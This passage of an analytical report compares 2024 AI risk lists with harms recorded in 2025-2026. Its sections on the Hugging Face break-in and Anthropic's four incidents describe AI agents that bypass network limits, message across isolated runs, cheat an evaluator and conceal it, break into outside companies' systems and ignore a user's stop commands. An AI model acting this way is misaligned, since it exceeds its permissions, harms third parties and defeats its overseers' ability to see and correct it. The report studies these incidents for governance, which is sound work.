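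But companies sometimes withhold more than this argument justifies. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it did not disclose some of its thresholds and results for CBRN weapons because they were sensitive. Publishing the step at which a model helps most could be dangerous. It is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the number of participants, the comparison group, the width of the interval or an overall limit such as "2.8 times". Anthropic published most of these for its main trial without evident harm. Hong and colleagues also published their analysis plan and code, which was easier because their tasks used harmless materials.

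Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three developers' reports with STREAM, a proposed standard for what such reports should disclose. If every report follows a shared standard like this, readers can see when a company has left something out, such as the comparison group.

Government testers can also examine information that the public should not see. Anthropic has worked with the US nuclear security agency since 2024 on nuclear and radiological risks. The agency gives even Anthropic only high-level results, and Anthropic does not publish them. For biology, Anthropic has shared its unpublished assessments with outside testing partners, and American and British government institutes have tested its models before release. This testing is a real check, but the public has to trust the people involved without seeing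 their evidence.

Those testers also depend on the companies' cooperation. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that access varies between developers, that companies often set the scope of the tests and that nobody has to act on the findings. SecureBio has an interest here because it is paid to carry out such tests. The EU may reduce this dependence by having its own tests developed. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it to develop biological evaluations, as part of a consortium that includes GovAI and SaferAI. The Office will have tests that no developer designed, but it is relying on a small circle of organisations that also publish recommendations on how to regulate these companies.

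An international working group described by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) is trying to make results comparable without sharing secrets. Its written work may draw only on lawfully public information and on discussion too general to help an attacker. Such a working group could agree on what to report and how to describe a comparison group, but it could not check whether a company's secret result was correct. It therefore complements government testing but cannot replace it.

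### Has a null result ever removed the category?

No leading developer appears to have dropped or downgraded biological weapons as a risk category because a trial found no effect. OpenAI kept the category after its GPT-4 study, and Anthropic kept it after a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people showed no sign of uplift. Even the internet-only group in Anthropic's pilot did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that a lack of hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many experts thought. The later trial weakens that inference, since more than nine in ten people in its internet-only group failed to complete the core tasks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all still have the category after that trial, and in September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public with safeguards on biology.

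The companies have a reasonable defence, because the next model may succeed where this one failed. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, soon challenged RAND's early conclusion, arguing that models could already guide motivated users. Safeguards also take months to build, so METR's author advises companies to develop them before a trial shows an urgent need.

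But under this defence, no trial can ever count against the category, because a positive result is a reason to act and a null result is always out of date. Keeping the category also means keeping filters that turn away some legitimate biologists. METR's author suggests running large trials about twice a year. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which is small for companies of this size, but it also occupied four people for more than a year. Developers could commit to relaxing their safeguards if several trials in a row, with current models and well-trained users, put the whole uncertainty interval below a limit set in advance. None of the three developers appears to have published such a rule.

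The closest example of a risk being removed from a developer's list involves radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's threshold for weapons covered both in 2025, but the current version of its policy has no threshold for either. Reassuring test results may have contributed to the change, or Anthropic may have decided to concentrate on the larger danger. Outsiders cannot tell whether test results led to the change, because the results of Anthropic's nuclear tests are secret.

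## How the lists compare with harms that occurred

Trials like those on biological weapons test one category at a time. Comparing the harms people had listed at the end of 2024 with those that followed gives a rougher check on whole lists.

### Rules for the comparison

The company lists come from the frameworks in force in December 2024. Google DeepMind's covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. OpenAI's covered cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and "model autonomy". Anthropic's had thresholds for CBRN and automated AI research. The other lists are the six mandatory categories in the first draft of the European Code, the three mechanisms Hugging Face proposed instead, the MIT repository and the AILuminate benchmark. International standards on AI risk name no specific harms, so nobody can score them this way.

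An event counts if it involved an AI system, happened between January 2025 and early December 2026, and is publicly documented. A list scores a hit if one of its categories plainly describes the event, and a partial hit if the event fits only a neighbouring or much broader category. Categories added later, such as Google's for manipulation, do not count.

A list can be right to include a harm that has not yet occurred. If an AI-assisted pandemic has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of two years without one is about 96%, so the lack of such a pandemic since 2024 is almost no evidence against the estimate. If the estimate were 50% a year, the chance of two years without one would be only 25%, and the estimate would start to look too high. The lists from 2024 gave no probabilities, so this comparison can show which harms they missed but not which categories were unnecessary.

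It also favours long lists, because someone who lists every conceivable harm never misses one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face called loss of control "speculative" in December 2024, and nineteen months later OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes what happened between May and July 2026. Nobody directed the individual steps. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed limits on their network access and exchanged messages across runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They also cheated an evaluator, attempted to conceal the cheating, and broke into some systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

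The agents were looking for answers to a very hard test. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have scored, but they wrongly believed the grader would reject it. The break-in therefore did not improve their scores. Some agents noted in their reasoning that they probably had no permission to attack an outside company. At least one paused over this, and another urged it to continue.

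An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how far it went. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. This delay is strong evidence for having a loss-of-control category, because people cannot direct or stop agents without knowing what the agents are doing.

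Yoshua Bengio, in the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that the break-in combined three conditions that researchers had warned about for years. The agents had a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed them to do so. The panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

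Better isolation would address careless security, but it might not contain an agent that understands the safeguards and plans around them. The incident is evidence for both explanations. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

Hannes Cools, a University of Amsterdam social scientist quoted by Governance Intelligence, objected to calling this a rogue AI. He argued that people had decided to switch off safeguards and that the AI had followed its instructions. OpenAI had indeed reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. But the agents' own doubts about permission fit poorly with the idea that they were only following instructions, and OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks.

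A more important limit, noted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), is that the agents never copied their own weights (the numbers that make up a model) out of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could still end their activity by stopping the runs. The incident therefore met the UN panel's definition of loss of control but not the stricter one in the February *International AI Safety Report*. Hugging Face had also complained in 2024 that the category lacked a clear definition, and that complaint has held up much better than the claim that the danger was speculative.

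Outsiders know little about the incident. Platformer reports that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days to study how and why the agents had cooperated. They produced a 91-page report, but three people could not check everything in that time.

OpenAI's 2024 list included model autonomy, but listing the risk did not prevent the break-in. Fifteen months earlier, in April 2025, the company had stopped tracking model autonomy with thresholds and moved related dangers to its research categories.

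### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in July, and the company later found a fourth. The same outside partner had built all the tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

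Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. By September it instead saw two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its targets were real. The other was recklessness, in which a model kept working on the task even when this could cause harm.

The company tested this by returning to points in the records, changing the evidence and letting the model continue. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, kept going as the signs of a real target became clearer and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated reconstruction, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.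 They were right, so the test doesn't measure how often they would do the same to a real company.

These cases are weaker evidence of lost control than OpenAI's. In each, a single model worked on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no wider goals and no attempt to hide anything. One model stopped after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most reruns.

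Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, including many from ordinary training, and found no other case as serious. An automated first pass flagged only 9.2 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude itself then reviewed those. In most of the others, the model probably had no opportunity to attack anyone, so the scan does not show that such behaviour occurs once in 120 million runs. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

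Anthropic had not anticipated any of this in its tests before release. The company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. A company can therefore list a danger and test for it, but still miss the form it takes in practice.

According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents at all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which lists new entries in the AI Incident Database, includes a small case that happened outside of testing. In February 2026 an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of alignment at Meta despite her commands to stop.

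### AI-found software flaws

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European experts all listed cyber offence as a risk in 2024. The number of new software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, much the same share as before. But there were twice as many flaws, so the number exploited also roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

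Defenders are finding many of these flaws, but repairing them takes longer. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. In a critical review that Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% had therefore been fixed, though some of the reports may have been recent.

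In October 2026, security researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. SC Media UK reported later that month that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but that mass attacks "remain elusive". AI has clearly made flaws easier to find, as predicted in the lists, but no attack has yet come close to causing severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

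Soon after the break-in, AI safety experts argued that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. They could argue this before OpenAI itself placed Astra at that level in September because the company had published a threshold that outsiders could check. Anthropic had not published one for cyberattacks.

### Harms that the company frameworks left out

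None of the three company frameworks covered sexual deepfakes, harm to chatbot users or discrimination. The evidence is most direct for sexual deepfakes, because making and sharing the picture is itself the harm. The UN panel's estimate of 1.2 million affected children covers eleven countries in the global South, but Atherton also lists reports of students making or sharing such pictures of classmates in Texas, Illinois and Tasmania, along with American criminal cases against men accused of publishing deepfake pornography.

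Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). Legislators added the ban to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. A year earlier, the expert-written Code had left assessment of the same harm optional. The two decisions do not contradict each other, because banning apps is different from requiring models to be assessed, but legislators evidently did not consider the risk minor.

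Harm to chatbot users is harder to establish. The AI Incident Database gained eleven entries on this subject between May and July 2026, but most are allegations. The entries include claims that ChatGPT helped someone plan a stabbing at a Finnish school, that it reinforced a man's delusions before he attempted suicide, and that chatbots from Character.AI, a company that makes AI companions, exposed an eleven-year-old to sexual and violent content.

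Such cases cannot show that chatbots raise the number of suicides. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. About 10,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have written to it beforehand. But a record of a conversation can show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice to someone in distress. A developer can test for that failure before release without knowing how many deaths it causes.

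Discrimination was on the European experts' first list, but it has the least satisfactory record of incidents. Two of the clearest recent entries are wrongful arrests in Maryland and Florida after false matches by facial recognition software. Both happened before 2025, and neither involved a general-purpose model. One allegation closer to the Code's subject is that Meta's AI-assisted layoffs in May 2026 fell disproportionately on employees on protected leave. Another entry concerns Eightfold AI's hiring software, but the complaint is that it secretly scored applicants, not that the scores were biased.

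The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that discrimination is rare. Rejected applicants have nothing to compare their rejection with, so journalists seldom have an event to report. The best evidence comes from controlled tests, such as the research CDT cited on prejudice against speakers of African American English, though employers' records could also provide it. The tests show that models can discriminate, but not how many people have lost jobs as a result.

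### The forecast of outages

Hugging Face also made its own forecasts in December 2024. It predicted that hackers would use AI to find and automatically exploit flaws and leaked secrets on a much larger scale, and this has held up well. It also predicted that errors in AI-generated code would cause a global outage like the CrowdStrike failure.

Within a week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. According to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

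There was an indirect connection, because organisations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found, and hurried fixes can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such fixes. Hugging Face had expected AI to write bad code, but not to find so many old flaws that people would cause failures while fixing them.

Its forecast therefore has no confirmed case yet. But two years without a large outage from AI-written code do not refute it, just as the absence of an AI-assisted pandemic in that time does not refute the CBRN category.

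### What the incident databases can count

Members of the public and specialists submit reports, mostly from the news, to the AI Incident Database. The database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and Atherton sorted them by theme.

| Theme | New entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | 18% |
| Political influence | 25 | 17% |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | 13% |
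| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 | 12% |
| Sexual abuse imagery | 12 | 8% |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 8% |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or delusion | 11 | 7% |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 7% |
| Public authorities, civil rights and automated decisions | 8 | 5% |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | 3% |

The company frameworks of 2024 covered few of these harms. Agents and cybersecurity account for 7% of the entries. Including political influence, which OpenAI's persuasion category partly covered, raises the share to 24%. Scams are the largest group, but none of the frameworks had a category for fraud. In one case, an elderly person in Ontario lost nearly $1 million to a scheme that used a deepfake of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney.

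The counts are a poor guide to how often each harm happens, as Atherton warns. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 entries on political influence concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around its election and then searched for older cases. A similar search in any other country might have produced a similar cluster. Some entries describe events from several years earlier, and several agent incidents from late July missed the cutoff.

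Many incidents also never reach the database. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of that coverage. These gaps also affect the annual totals. RockCyber, citing the AI Index, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. More harm, more use of AI and more attention from journalists could each have contributed to the rise.

Researchers at MIT run the *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts about 1,600 of the database's entries into the repository's categories. In the tracker, the largest domain is malicious actors, mostly because of fraud and scams, followed by AI system safety. Most entries in the safety domain concern systems that were not capable or reliable enough for their task. Socioeconomic and environmental harm never accounts for more than three incidents a year. This low figure results from the method, since job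 losses and energy use build up gradually and are hard to record as incidents.

Harm inside AI companies is probably even more underrepresented, because reporters cannot observe a test on a company's servers the way they can photograph a robotaxi in a flooded street. Only 2% of the tracker's entries arose before a model's release, yet the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's four incidents all took place during internal or pre-release testing.

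The tracker also relies on language models to classify the entries. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared the models' classifications with those of two human reviewers on ten incidents. The reviewers agreed only fairly well on severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The best models did about as well as the reviewers. Ten incidents are too few to show how accurate the tracker is, but even careful readers evidently disagree about how bad an incident was.

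Compulsory reporting could correct some of this bias. In July 2025 only China and the EU required reports of incidents with general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the public knows about the break-in only because the two companies chose to disclose it, and that no current policy would have required them to report it, even to a government.

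Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that it did, but that it may not require reports of future incidents. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. If Küsters is right, the databases will keep missing the kind of incident that matters most for the loss-of-control category.

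### The score

The table applies the rules to six kinds of event. Discrimination is the weakest entry, since the recent incidents are mostly allegations.

| Event since 2024 | Company frameworks | First draft of the Code | Hugging Face's proposal | MIT repository | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents breaking out of tests | OpenAI, Google DeepMind; Anthropic in part | Hit | Miss | Hit | Miss |
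| AI-found flaws and their exploitation | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Hit | Hit | Hit | Partial |
| Scams with cloned voices and faces | OpenAI in part | Partial | Partial | Hit | Partial |
| Sexual deepfakes | Miss | Miss | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| Harm to chatbot users | Miss | Miss | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| Discrimination | Miss | Hit | Hit | Hit | Miss |

The MIT repository lists a matching risk for each of the six events, as expected with more than twenty subdomains. But it doesn't rank the risks, so a regulator could not have learned from it which events to prepare for. AILuminate did well on harms that a chatbot can cause in a single reply but did not cover those caused by agents.

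Among the shorter lists, the first draft of the Code did best, with three hits and a partial one. OpenAI's framework had two hits and a partial one, Google DeepMind's had two hits, and Anthropic's had only a partial one. The draft scored higher than OpenAI's framework only because it included discrimination, which the experts later made optional. By these rules, the four mandatory risks in the final Code would score the same as OpenAI's 2024 framework. If the experts had kept their first list and added abuse imagery, as CDT Europe asked, the Code would have had four hits.

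Hugging Face's proposal and OpenAI's framework scored equally well, but each failed on a different event. Unlike the developers, critics who wanted evidence first were wrong about the agents, but they were right about several present harms. The developers left out harms that were already happening.

The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, a month too late to be included in the table. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the report said that expert opinion on loss of control varied "greatly", with some calling it implausible and others likely. Presenting the danger as uncertain was a better guide to 2026 than confidently dismissing it would have been.

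Six events are too few to rank the lists reliably. Even if the events were a random sample of AI harms, a list that included three of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The sample is also not random. Three of the events are in the table because critics had complained that companies left them out, which lowers the companies' scores. The same frameworks would have scored very well on a table of six cyberattacks.

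The comparison also gives every event equal weight and tests only the category names. Developers wrote their frameworks to prevent catastrophes, and none of these events was a catastrophe by their definitions. A single engineered pandemic would outweigh every other row and make the biological category look like the most important entry on any of the lists. The record since 2024 is good evidence that the company frameworks were too narrow to serve as general lists of AI harms, and that critics were wrong to dismiss loss of control. But that record is too short to show whether developers chose the right catastrophes to focus on.
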